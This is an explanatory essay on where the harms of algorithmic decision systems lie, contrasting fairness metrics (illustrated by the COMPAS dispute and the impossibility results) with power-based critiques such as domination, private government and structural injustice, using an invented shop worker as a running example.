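# Ethics or power: where the harms of algorithmic decision systems lie

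## What these systems are and what it means to locate a harm

An algorithmic decision system turns data about people into decisions about them. Banks use such systems to grant loans, courts to set bail, welfare agencies to choose which claims to investigate, and employers to hire, schedule, pay and dismiss. The term covers the software, the goal someone set for it, the records it uses, the staff who act on its output, and any procedure for challenging the result.

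Critics of algorithmic decision systems disagree about where the harms lie. Under the ethics framing, a system does harm when its design or operation fails to meet a moral standard, most often fairness. Under the power framing, the harm comes from who controls the system and who is subject to it. Comparing the two requires first deciding what counts as a system, what counts as a harm, and what it means for a harm to lie somewhere.

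### The parts of a decision system

Denise is an invented worker at an invented chain of hardware shops. The chain's software scored her when she applied, sets her shifts every week and flags her absences. This setting is typical. Narayanan (2025) points out in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that employers use automated screening mainly for jobs in places like shops and call centres, and rarely for the psychologists and engineers who build the tools.

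| Part | Hiring score | Shift software | Absence flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Fewer new hires leaving within six months | Lower wage bill per sale | Fewer unplanned absences |
| Data | Questionnaire, job history | Past sales, workers' stated availability | Time-clock records |
| Model | Estimated chance that an applicant stays six months | Forecast of customers per quarter hour | Count of missing clock-ins over 90 days |
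| Cut-off | 60 per cent | Fewest expected customers that justify one more worker | Three |
| Person who acts | Store manager, who sees only applicants above the cut-off | Store manager, who publishes the schedule | Store manager, who issues a written warning |
| Appeal | None | Swaps, if the manager agrees | None |

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reduce a case like the hiring score to a few symbols. M, which they call "merit", is the trait the decision-maker cares about. For Denise's chain, M is 1 if a new hire stays six months and 0 if she leaves sooner. The chain cannot observe M in advance, so it uses a model to estimate the expected value of M for people with the applicant's recorded features, x. This estimate is written m(x). Each hire costs c. The chain gains M − c from each person it hires and nothing from the rest, so it does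 best on average by hiring exactly those applicants whose m(x) is greater than c. If c is 0.6, the chain hires Denise, whose estimate is 0.64, but not an applicant whose estimate is 0.58. Kasy and Abebe use a separate symbol, Y, for what the applicant cares about, such as her income, and Y is not part of the employer's calculation.

The parts can change independently. If the chain lowered its cut-off to 0.55, it would hire the applicant it now ignores, using the same model and data. Where to put a cut-off is a value judgement, and researchers often avoid it. Narayanan cites an exception, a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Respondents feared jail so much that, by Stevenson and Mayson's estimate, no existing risk tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify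 jailing them before trial. Lowering the risk score required for detention would not solve this problem, and raising it might mean that no one is detained.

The person who acts on the output matters as much. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants did. Stevenson, whom Narayanan quotes, found that the gap arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did. Within any one county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups. Inspecting the scores could not have revealed the cause. Liu, Raji, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, count the institution around a model as part of the basic problem, and in this report "system" includes that institution.

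### Harm and wrong

A harm is a setback to someone's interests, whether or not anyone did wrong. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg observed that an earthquake or a plague can do enormous harm in the ordinary sense of the word. For legal purposes he wanted a stricter definition, under which one person harms another only by acting faultily, without excuse, and in violation of the other's right. Perry (2003) drops these conditions in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*. He argues that fault may determine whether someone deserves blame or owes damages, but that a person who damages another's interests has harmed her either way. Perry's usage is better here because a definition that required fault would partly settle the argument in favor of the ethics framing before anyone had looked at a case.

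A wrong is a breach of what someone is owed. Suppose Denise and a clearly better qualified colleague apply for the same supervisor's post, and the colleague gets it. Denise has lost out on something that would have benefited her, but nobody has wronged her.

Conversely, someone can be wronged without being made worse off. Healey (2017), in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, discusses Arthur Ripstein's example of a man who lets himself into your house without damaging the lock, naps in your bed in a hairnet and clean pyjamas, and leaves no trace. Denise might be wronged in the same way if a store manager scrolled through the location history in her shift app out of curiosity, told nobody and did nothing with it.

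Healey argues that interests explain the wrong indirectly. Because people have interests in privacy and autonomy, they may reasonably expect others to keep out of their houses, and anyone who defeats that expectation wrongs them whether or not those interests suffer. He also mentions a rival explanation, that people have an interest in controlling what happens to them and their property for its own sake, in which case the nap did set back an interest. He has some sympathy for this idea but doubts that our judgement about such cases rests on it.

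This matters a good deal for the power framing. Some of its defenders object to domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not that power is used. In a month when every shift the software gives Denise happens to suit her, her employer still has unchecked power over her schedule. If control over one's own time is an interest in itself, that power harms her even in that month. If it isn't, the power may wrong or threaten her, but it has not yet harmed her.

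A setback also has to be measured against some baseline. The usual account is counterfactual, and Hanna's *Harm* (2015) states it this way: an event harms someone overall if she would have been better off had it not happened. Perry prefers to compare a person with how she stood before. The applicant at 0.58 had no job before the software rejected her and has none now, so a before-and-after comparison of her employment shows no change, though she might be working if there had been no cut-off. In the abstract printed in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Adam Wingårdh calls counterfactual accounts dominant and thinks the familiar objections to them have limited force, though he raises a new one. It is hard to do without the counterfactual baseline when assessing decisions that withhold things, which is much of what these systems do.

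### Three ways to locate a harm

Denise clocks in and works her full eight-hour shift, but the time clock loses her record because of an obscure fault in an update the software vendor installed overnight. She has had two real absences since January, so this false one brings the count to three and the software flags her. Head office has told store managers to act on every flag within a day and not to discuss it with the worker first. Her manager, who served customers beside her for the whole shift, signs a written warning.

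Someone looking for the cause of the harm will probably start with the update, because it made this day different from others, though the warning also depended on the rule of three, the instruction from head office and the manager's signature. But identifying a cause doesn't establish that anyone is answerable for the harm. In Vallentyne's *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, a person flicks a light switch that someone has secretly rigged to a bomb. The flick causes the explosion, but the person had no reason to expect one. If the fault really could not have been foreseen, the technician who installed the update is in much the same position.

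Head office looks more answerable because it knew that clocks fail and forbade the one conversation that would have exposed the mistake, but getting it to answer could be hard. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) return to four barriers that their co-author Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996. So many people contribute to an outcome that no one can trace responsibility ("many hands"); developers treat bugs as nobody's fault; people blame the computer; and software firms own their products without being liable for them. Denise could meet all four in a single phone call. Cooper and colleagues also adopt the political scientist Mark Bovens's idea of accountability as a relation in which an actor must explain itself to a forum that can question it, judge it and perhaps impose a penalty. Under this definition, a company may have to answer for a harm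 through an officer who did nothing to cause it but who has the necessary rank or can explain what happened.

Locating a harm can also mean finding where a remedy works best. In this shop, that is with the store manager, who knew the flag was false and needed only permission to cancel it. Lawyers and economists call whoever can prevent a loss most cheaply the best or cheapest cost avoider, and the term does not imply blame. The Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider* illustrates the idea with a factory that pollutes a neighbouring household. If moving house costs less than any other solution, the household is the best cost avoider, even though it did not cause the pollution.

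Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, would look further up the chain, to the firm that controls the training data, the model and the monitoring. Writing about medical AI, autonomous vehicles and credit scoring, he argues that courts concentrate on the human who used discretion at the end of the chain, although only the firm can see risk across a whole population. Both answers can be right about Denise, depending on how many shops are affected. The manager can deal with one clock that loses records, but if the update has reached four hundred shops, the vendor can stop the problem in an afternoon, while each manager would have to catch it separately.

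Even in a single small incident, the vendor may have caused the harm, head office may be answerable for it, and the store manager may be able to fix it most easily. People who say that a harm "really" lies in the algorithm, or in the employer's power, often do not say whether they mean what caused it, who is answerable for it, or where it is easiest to fix.

### The two framings

The dispute between the ethics and power framings grew out of audits. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported racial disparities in the errors of COMPAS, software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the resulting controversy jump-started the research literature. Narayanan recalls that within a few years the idea that an algorithm could be biased went from the fringe to near consensus, and vendors of hiring software were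 advertising the bias audits they had passed. More structural criticism followed, including the question of whether some systems should exist at all. In April 2021 MIT Technology Review published an interview by Hao (2021) titled *Stop talking about AI ethics. It's time to talk about power*.

In the broad sense, ethics includes the question of who may rule whom, so an objection to unchecked power is an ethical objection, and the title's contrast between ethics and power makes little sense. The two terms are useful only in a narrow sense. The ethics framing locates the harm in a system that is designed or operated in a way that fails to meet a moral standard. The standard is usually comparative, so Denise would complain that the software treats her worse than a colleague who is like her in the relevant ways. It can also be non-comparative, since anyone deserves an accurate record of the hours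 she worked, however the software treats other people.

The power framing places the harm in the relation between those who control the system and those subject to it. Kasy and Abebe make this precise by asking who gets to pick the objective. *Collect, Analyze, Imagine, Teach*, a chapter of D'Ignazio and Klein's book *Data Feminism* (2020), traces the relevant power along lines of race, gender and class that are much older than any software. D'Ignazio and Klein contrast two columns of concepts. Under "concepts that secure power" they list ethics, bias, fairness, accountability, transparency and understanding algorithms, which they say locate the source of the problem in individuals or technical systems. The other column lists justice, oppression, equity, co-liberation, reflexivity and an understanding of history, culture and context.

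D'Ignazio and Klein's argument for the right-hand column involves all three kinds of location. They say that flawed people and flawed systems exist but are not the root cause, that focusing on them excuses structural oppression, and that this focus narrows the range of responses people consider. A reader could accept the claim about causes and still hold that the best available remedy in a given organization this year is to repair the software. D'Ignazio and Klein allow for this, since they call technological fixes sometimes "necessary and important".

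### The substitution test

The substitution test is a way to compare the framings case by case. It is this reference's own device, not an established method. For a given harmful decision system, the test involves two imagined changes, made one at a time. The first repairs the model and any bad data that feed it, and leaves everything else alone. The second leaves the model as it is and changes only the position of the affected person, for instance by giving her an appeal to someone who can reverse the decision, or enough savings to walk away. The final step is to compare the harm that remains after each change.

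Suppose, with invented figures, that the chain's absence flags lead to 500 damaging warnings a year. Lost clock records cause 200 of them, and the other 300 are based on accurate records of days when, say, a worker's child was ill. Repairing the clocks perfectly would still leave those 300 warnings. An appeal process that overturned four in five warnings, whatever their cause, would leave only 100, which would favor the power framing. But if most workers were too frightened or too busy to appeal and only one in five warnings was overturned, 400 would remain and repairing the clocks would be the better change. The answer depends on facts like these, which can't be worked out from either framing's principles.

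The count of harms must include only setbacks that both sides recognise, such as lost pay or a lost job. Counting subjection itself as a harm decides the result in advance, because fixing a clock could never reduce that harm.

Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, propose a related test that changes something much larger. They ask whether a piece of evidence would still be informative without structural injustice, meaning disadvantage that arises as many people follow accepted rules. Camera footage of a crime would pass, but a forecast built on past crime locations often would not, because segregation and disinvestment helped to concentrate crime in those places. A forecast of pickpocketing at a busy station would still pass. When evidence fails the test, they urge more caution in using it to punish. One could also ask whether the two-year gap in Denise's job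 history would still predict an early exit if childcare were cheap. However, their test assesses only evidence, so a system could pass it and still issue warnings that nobody can contest.

The substitution test has limits when a harm has more than one cause. Denise's false warning required both a lost record and a manager with no authority to check, so changing either would have prevented it. Each change therefore gets full credit under the test, and because the credits add up to 200 per cent, they cannot be shares of the blame. The test also fails when either cause would have been enough alone. Perry describes an American case, *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway*, in which two separate fires joined and burned down a house that either would have destroyed. Removing only one fire would not have saved the house, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither mattered. If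 the absence flag and the shift software would each have been enough to make Denise lose her job, the test will miss both unless someone also tries the two changes together.

Both substitutions also leave out the objective. If a chain stopped trying to minimise its wage bill, Denise's hours might be quite different, even though the chain had not changed its model or directly changed her position.

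Finally, the test bears on a harm's cause and remedy but does very little to establish who should answer for it. If an appeal would clear nearly all the warnings that came from the vendor's faulty update, that is a strong reason to set up an appeal, but the vendor should still have to explain the update.

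## Fairness as a property of the algorithm

Most research within the ethics framing concerns one part of the system, the model, and one kind of failure, unequal treatment of groups. Its main tools are fairness metrics, statistical tests of whether a model treats groups alike. Anyone with the right records can calculate one, which is a large part of their appeal. But there are many metrics (the philosopher Brian Hedden surveyed eleven, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and a model that passes one will often fail another.

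### Three metrics

Suppose Denise's chain buys a tool that flags staff who are likely to quit within six months. The chain employs 1,000 women and 1,000 men. Half the women and a quarter of the men do quit, and these shares are the groups' base rates. F = 1 means that the tool flags a worker, Q = 1 means that the worker quits, and G is the worker's group, w for women or m for men. The vertical bar means "given".

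Demographic parity requires the tool to flag the same share of each group:

P(F = 1 | G = w) = P(F = 1 | G = m)

This formula does not include whether people quit, so a tool that flagged 30 per cent of each group at random would satisfy it. Chouldechova (2017) calls this criterion statistical parity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. She thinks it suits hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but finds it hard to justify for predicting crime.

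Predictive parity requires a flag to be equally reliable in each group. Among the workers whom the tool flags, the same share must go on to quit:

P(Q = 1 | F = 1, G = w) = P(Q = 1 | F = 1, G = m)

Statisticians call the quantity on each side the positive predictive value, or PPV. Calibration is closely related, but it applies to every score the model gives, not only to those above a cut-off. Its stricter form requires that, of the workers given a 70 per cent chance of quitting, 70 per cent of the women and 70 per cent of the men do quit.

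Error-rate balance starts from what people actually did. It has two parts:

P(F = 1 | Q = 0, G = w) = P(F = 1 | Q = 0, G = m)

P(F = 0 | Q = 1, G = w) = P(F = 0 | Q = 1, G = m)

The first line compares false positive rates, the share of stayers the tool wrongly flags. The second compares false negative rates, the share of quitters it misses. The denominator of the false positive rate is everyone who stayed, which is easily confused with everyone the tool flagged.

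### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS, sold by Northpointe (now equivant), turns a defendant's questionnaire answers and criminal record into a risk score from 1 to 10. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whether to release people before trial. In 2016 ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed there over two years and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and any score of 5 or more as "higher risk" (*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*).

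They then compared error rates. Of 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, 805 (45 per cent) had a higher-risk score, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23 per cent). Among defendants who did have a new arrest, the opposite error was more common for white defendants, 48 per cent of whom had low scores, compared with 28 per cent of Black defendants.

Chouldechova checked whether a difference in criminal records might account for this. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. When she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the ratio fell to 1.72, so these factors explain some of the gap but leave much of it unexplained.

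Northpointe analysed the same data and, in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, rejected the conclusion of racial bias. It relied on predictive parity. Among defendants with higher-risk scores, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants had a new arrest, so the label indicated roughly the same likelihood of a new arrest for both groups. Chouldechova also found that COMPAS satisfies predictive parity at the cut-off ProPublica used and at higher ones.

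So each side was right about its own metric. Both had counted the same people but divided by different totals. A judge who sees a higher-risk score wants to know how often people with that score are arrested again, which is the rate that predictive parity concerns. A defendant who will not be arrested again has more reason to care how often such people get a higher-risk score.

ProPublica also made a mistake that became known only three years later. To observe everyone for two years, the reporters should have left out people scored after 1 April 2014. They left out those with no new arrest but kept 998 who had been arrested again. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, removed these 998 people and recalculated.

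| | Black, original | White, original | Black, corrected | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% | 43% | 30% |
| New arrest, among those scored higher risk (PPV) | 63% | 59% | 55% | 49% |
| Higher-risk score, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% | 28% | 49% |

ProPublica's central finding still holds, because the extra people all had new arrests and so could not affect the false positive rate. The vendor's defence is slightly weaker, because the gap in PPV widens a little and a higher-risk label on a white defendant is wrong about half the time. Barenstein describes these files as perhaps the most widely used dataset in the field, and Kasy and Abebe are among those who later recalculated from them.

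Every figure in the table relies on new arrests, which are an imperfect measure of reoffending. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics under which police cleared only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes, so some people in the "no new arrest" rows probably did reoffend. If the police catch offenders in one group more often than in the other, both sides' metrics could mislead.

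### Why the metrics conflict

The quitting tool shows why it is hard to satisfy both ProPublica and Northpointe, even with a better model. Suppose that, among women and men alike, 80 per cent of the tool's flags are correct and it catches 80 per cent of the people who quit.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Quit | 500 | 250 |
| Quitters flagged (80% of quitters) | 400 | 200 |
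| All flags (80% correct) | 500 | 250 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 50 |
| Stayers | 500 | 750 |
| Stayers wrongly flagged | 20% | 6.7% |

A woman who intends to stay is three times as likely to be flagged as a man who intends to stay, though nothing in the tool singles out women. More women than men quit, so the tool flags more women, and a fifth of those flags are wrong. Because fewer women than men intend to stay, these mistakes affect a larger share of them. The tool also fails demographic parity because it flags half the women and a quarter of the men.

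Chouldechova puts the relation into one equation. Let p be the base rate and let FPR and FNR be the false positive and false negative rates. Then:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20 per cent, for the women and one third × 0.25 × 0.8, or 6.7 per cent, for the men. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool makes no wrong flags or no correct ones.

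These measures cannot all be equal across groups, and Chouldechova lists three options. The first is to keep the flags equally reliable and equalise the false positive rates, but let the miss rates differ. To bring the women's false positive rate down to 6.7 per cent this way, the tool could catch only 133 of the 500 women who quit. Doing the same with COMPAS would mean missing about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who reoffend, up from 28 per cent. The second option is to leave the false positive rates unequal, as in the table. The third is to give up predictive parity, for instance by setting a different cut-off for each group, and Chouldechova thinks this may be the best choice in some cases.

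Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, without any cut-off. They require calibration in each group, and they also require that stayers have the same average score in both groups and that quitters do too. Call these two averages x and y. If the scores are calibrated, they must add up to the number of people who actually quit. Dividing by the size of the group gives:

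(1 − p)x + py = p

With p at a half, the women's equation simplifies to x + y = 1. With p at a quarter, the men's simplifies to 3x + y = 1. Both can hold only if x is 0 and y is 1, which means that every stayer scores zero, every quitter scores 100 per cent, and the model never errs. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and have many solutions. All three conditions can therefore hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a model can nearly satisfy all three only when it is close to one of these two cases. The same limits apply to a manager's judgement, because the proof does not depend on how the scores were produced.

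Kleinberg had started out hoping to repair COMPAS. "We thought, can we fix it?" he told ProPublica for *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. By December 2016 four research groups had independently found that no score could be equally predictive for Black and white defendants and also have equal error rates for both, as long as the two groups reoffended at different rates. Nathan Srebro, a member of one of the research groups, thought equal error rates should take priority, because otherwise one group of defendants bears the burden of the model's uncertainty. Chouldechova showed that reinterpreting the scores could balance the errors, but a higher-risk label would then be correct 69 per cent of the time for Black defendants and 59 per cent for white ones. Northpointe declined to comment, and Broward County made no changes.

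The impossibility result concerns only particular statistics. Ben Green and Lily Hu, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, complain that treating it as a limit on fairness itself is "mistaking the map for the territory". *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) defines a condition weaker than calibration, called Spanning, that a model can satisfy together with error-rate balance outside trivial cases. Whether that is reassuring depends on which of the conditions fairness requires.

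### What a gap shows

Hedden argues that fairness requires hardly any of them. He imagines that everyone carries a coin with a known chance of landing heads, and that the task is to predict who will be a "heads person". The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which summarises the argument while presenting a reply to it, says the rule is to predict heads whenever the chance is above 50 per cent. No other rule could predict better, and this one doesn't depend on who holds the coin.

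In an invented example, two rooms hold 100 people each. In room A, 60 people have coins with an 80 per cent chance of heads and 40 have coins with a 5 per cent chance. In room B, 50 people have coins with a 60 per cent chance and 50 have coins with a 40 per cent chance. On average, 50 people in each room will toss heads, so the base rates are equal. Yet the rule predicts heads for 60 people in room A and 50 in room B, and those predictions are right 80 per cent of the time in A and 60 per cent in B. Among people who toss tails, it wrongly predicts heads for 24 per cent in A and 40 per cent in B. Among people who toss heads, it wrongly predicts tails for 4 per cent in A and 40 per cent in B. The rule fails all three metrics, although it is hard to say whom it has treated unfairly.

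The coin example satisfies calibration, because an 80 per cent coin has the same chance of landing heads in either room. Hedden thinks fairness does require calibration. If the same score were evidence of different things in different groups, anyone relying on it would be treating people differently because of their group.

I find nothing wrong with the arithmetic, but the coins carry a good deal of the argument.

 

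An employer can nearly always learn more about a worker, but once you know a coin's chance of heads, there is nothing more to learn about it. If the chain's records reveal less about the women than about the men, perhaps because more of the women are new, the tool will make more mistakes about women, and the chain could have done something about that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Seth Lazar and Jake Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably burdening everyone else. The people in Room B can't make this complaint, because nobody could make the predictions about their coins more accurate.

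A calibrated tool can also treat groups very differently. A tool that gave every woman a score of 50 per cent and every man a score of 25 per cent would be perfectly calibrated, yet with a cut-off at 40 per cent it would flag all the women and none of the men. Hedden can accept this because he claims only that calibration is necessary for fairness, but others doubt that it is even necessary. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, observes that people do not think a lack of calibration amounts to unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and he sees little reason to judge algorithms differently. Lily Hu objects that unless a model is perfectly accurate, calibrating it for women and men will leave it miscalibrated for some other pair of groups, so its scores never mean the same thing for everyone.

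The best-known defence of error rates as a measure of fairness, Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), argues that predictive parity concerns what to believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns what to do to her. Anyone who acts on an imperfect prediction has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. A court that detains many harmless people to avoid releasing a few dangerous ones has made that decision, whether or not it has said so, and fairness requires it to weigh the mistakes the same way for Black and white defendants. Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In ProPublica's counts, that ratio was about 1.5 for Black defendants and about 0.76 for white defendants.

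Hellman takes a difference in this ratio as a reason to suspect unfairness, but not as unfair in itself. The coin example shows why the difference can't prove unfairness. The rule weighs the two mistakes identically in both rooms, yet it produces 12 false alarms and 2 misses in room A, and 20 of each in room B. The quitting tool, by contrast, makes one false alarm per miss for both women and men, so it would raise no suspicion on Hellman's measure, even though it wrongly flags women who stay at three times the rate of men who stay.

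Whether that threefold gap matters depends on what happens to the people the tool flags, which none of the three formulas takes into account. If managers stop training them, 100 women who meant to stay lose out, and women have the stronger complaint. If managers offer them a bonus to stay, those 100 women get money for something they would have done anyway, and the quitters the tool missed are the ones with a grievance. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same point about COMPAS, where extra false positives look unfair if the result is jail but not if it is access to helpful services.

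This is a good reason to use metrics as diagnostics, to help an auditor decide where to look, rather than as constraints that a model must satisfy. Forcing a metric to be equal across groups can be harmful. The chain could equalise its false positive rates by flagging another 100 of the men who stay, chosen at random. The rate would then be 20 per cent for both groups, but no woman would be better off and 100 men would be worse off. In a talk abstract printed in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Sharad Goel similarly warns that requiring equal error rates can hurt the groups it is supposed to protect. He generally prefers to treat people of similar risk similarly.

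Fairness metrics can mislead even when used only as diagnostics. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) points out that auditors usually compute a single figure and compare it with a fixed threshold, which is misleading when groups are small. In a shop where ten women stay in their jobs, wrongly flagging one of them as likely to leave changes the women's false positive rate by ten percentage points. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that account for group size and can report that there is too little data to reach a conclusion. A model may also favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the overall results match even though the model reaches them differently for each group. To detect this, Ferrara and his co-authors train a second model to predict people's group from explanations of the first model's decisions. If it predicts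 better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently.

Under the "four-fifths rule" in employment law, an auditor becomes concerned if one group's selection rate falls below 80 per cent of another's. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* objects that this is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and that it both flags harmless practices and misses ones that deserve scrutiny. Still, one advantage of a fixed limit written into, say, a bias-audit law is that it would bind a company whatever the company's own inquiries found. Without such a limit, a company that treats every gap as a prompt for further inquiry can keep inquiring until it finds an innocent explanation.

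### When the employer caused the quitting

Suppose the auditor does ask why the women quit so often. Most of them work on the tills, where the shift software changes their hours at a few days' notice, while most of the men work fixed shifts in the warehouse. Denise's colleagues leave because they cannot arrange childcare around a schedule they have not seen. When the chain tries fixed shifts on the tills in a few shops, the women there quit at the same rate as the men.

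The tool's data are accurate because payroll records who actually left, so there is no gap like the one between arrests and offences. The flags are as reliable for women as for men. Repairing the model, the first half of the substitution test, would therefore change nothing. But if the chain denies training to the workers it flags, it penalises them for a likelihood of leaving that it created.

The ethics framing still offers grounds for concern here. Hellman argues elsewhere, in work the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, that people have a moral reason not to compound an earlier injustice by carrying it into a new decision, even when their data are correct. Other reasons can outweigh it, and it applies only if the unstable shifts were unjust to begin with, which the chain would surely dispute. But if they were, the reason seems especially strong, since the chain would be compounding its own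 injustice. Benjamin Eidelson's argument does not depend on finding an original wrong. He argues that decisions like these keep disadvantage tied to traits such as sex and race, and that this pattern does damage.

Both arguments depend on a historical fact that no fairness metric includes. The proof by Kleinberg and colleagues is so general because it assumes nothing about how the outcomes came about. It takes the base rates as given, but the chain affects its own base rates by setting the shifts. If everyone had fixed shifts, women and men would both quit at a rate of 25 per cent, and the metrics would no longer conflict.

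The disparity would also disappear completely if the chain put the warehouse on unstable shifts too and the men began to quit at a rate of 50 per cent. If the tool stayed as accurate as before, it would then flag the same share of each group, its flags would be equally reliable for both, and its error rates would match. The tool would pass all three metrics whether everyone worked stable or unstable shifts, although 500 people would quit in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

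## Power, domination and their relation to ethics

If someone objects, regardless of the fairness metrics, to Denise's chain deciding how many of its workers will quit, they are objecting to the chain's power. But critics of power use the word in several senses, and some of the harms they describe are not caused by any powerful person.

### Four concepts

A faster till gives the chain more power to serve customers, which is unobjectionable. Power over people, by contrast, is a relation between agents. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) says that A has power over B when A can significantly affect B's interests, options, beliefs and desires, but B cannot do the same to A. The chain can cut Denise's pay, take away her Saturday shift, or send her a message that makes Sunday shifts look more popular than they are. Lazar assesses such power by its degree (how large and robust its effects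 are), its scope (how much of a person's life it reaches) and its concentration (how many people one agent holds it over). Kasy and Abebe instead measure power by the weight that a system's decisions implicitly give to each person's welfare.

Domination is narrower than power. The idea comes from ancient Rome, where a slave counted as unfree even if the master was kind and left him alone. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines interference as removing one of a person's options, replacing it with another (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An agent dominates a person in some choice if the agent can interfere in it more or less at will. A lifeguard who may order swimmers out of the water only when there is a dangerous current has power over them but does not dominate them. If the lifeguard had unlimited power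 to decide who is fit to swim, that would be domination, even while everyone was allowed to swim.

Pettit's example of a lenient dominator is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets the worker say anything at election time. The worker still speaks by permission, which the employer could withdraw. The worker need not know about this power, but the employer must, because someone who does not know they have the means to interfere cannot really use them.

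Pettit treats some domination as more serious than others, and as clearly objectionable when it affects basic liberties. These are the choices that matter for living well in a given society, such as managing one's own affairs, moving house or entering contracts. People have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without the other's power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference. Law provides most of this protection, but social norms and the risk of disgrace can also restrain the powerful.

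Elizabeth Anderson applies the idea to work in *When the Market Was “Left”* and the lecture that followed it. She argues that government exists wherever some people can give others orders backed by sanctions, so a state is only one example. A government is private with respect to the people it governs if they have no say in how it runs and no standing to demand that it consider their interests, except perhaps in narrow circumstances. Anderson thinks most American workplaces fit this description, and she compares the chief executive to a dictator and dismissal to exile. Employers' authority often extends beyond working hours. Only about half of American workers had at least partial legal protection for what they said off duty, and Penn State University threatened to charge staff $100 a month if they refused to answer a health survey that asked about their sexual conduct and pregnancy plans.

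Domination is part of private government, but it can also occur without any government. A mugger in an empty alley can interfere with a passer-by at will, yet he runs no institution and issues no standing rules. Pettit accepts that the mugger dominates. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* argues from this case that defining domination as a capacity to interfere risks making it far too broad. Anderson's concept of private government avoids this problem because it requires an established relation of command.

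Structural injustice can arise without anyone directing it. Young (2003), in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, describes Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. A developer buys her building to convert it into condominiums. The few flats near her job cost too much, and the ones she can afford are a long bus ride away, so she spends her savings on a car. She finds a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes' drive from work, but the landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit, which she no longer has, so she now faces homelessness.

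Nobody in this story sets out to hurt Sandy, and one letting agent goes out of his way to help her. Young argues that she still suffers an injustice, because her trouble is a predictable result of what renters, buyers, lenders, developers and planners normally do, rather than her own fault or simple bad luck. Few of these people could trace her eviction to their own decisions.

Each of these complaints differs from a complaint of unfair treatment. A chain could dominate all its workers equally, and a landlord could ask every applicant for the same deposit. Someone can also treat a person unfairly in a single transaction without having much power over her.

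### Three cases

Three invented cases show how the concepts differ. In the first, Denise's chain has shift software that always gives everyone the hours they ask for, but head office can change the policy whenever it likes. In the second, one small paint shop uses a biased hiring tool while twenty other shops nearby are hiring without it. In the third, every employer in a town has adopted unstable shifts, each for its own reasons.

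| Complaint | Generous schedule | Biased paint shop | Unstable shifts everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair treatment | No | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Domination | Yes, unless something checks head office | Hardly any | By each worker's own employer, but not by all employers together |
| Private government | Yes, if workers have no say | No, applicants are not yet employees | Within each workplace only |
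| Structural injustice | Not in itself | Only if the bias is part of a wider pattern | Yes |

The generous schedule is the clearest test of the power framing because nothing in the software needs repair. No one has lost pay or a job, so the substitution test would show no harm. But if Denise notices a blocked fire exit, she may keep quiet because she doesn't want to lose her free Fridays. Her employer's power would then have affected her without anyone changing the schedule.

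Pettit agrees that people have more to worry about as interference becomes more likely, but he thinks being in someone's power is a separate ground for concern, however small the probability. On his view, Denise has reason for concern even if head office is unlikely to change the policy. He distinguishes being in someone's power from the possibility that someone will acquire such power in future. Head office can already change Denise's shifts, whereas a rival chain would first have to buy the company.

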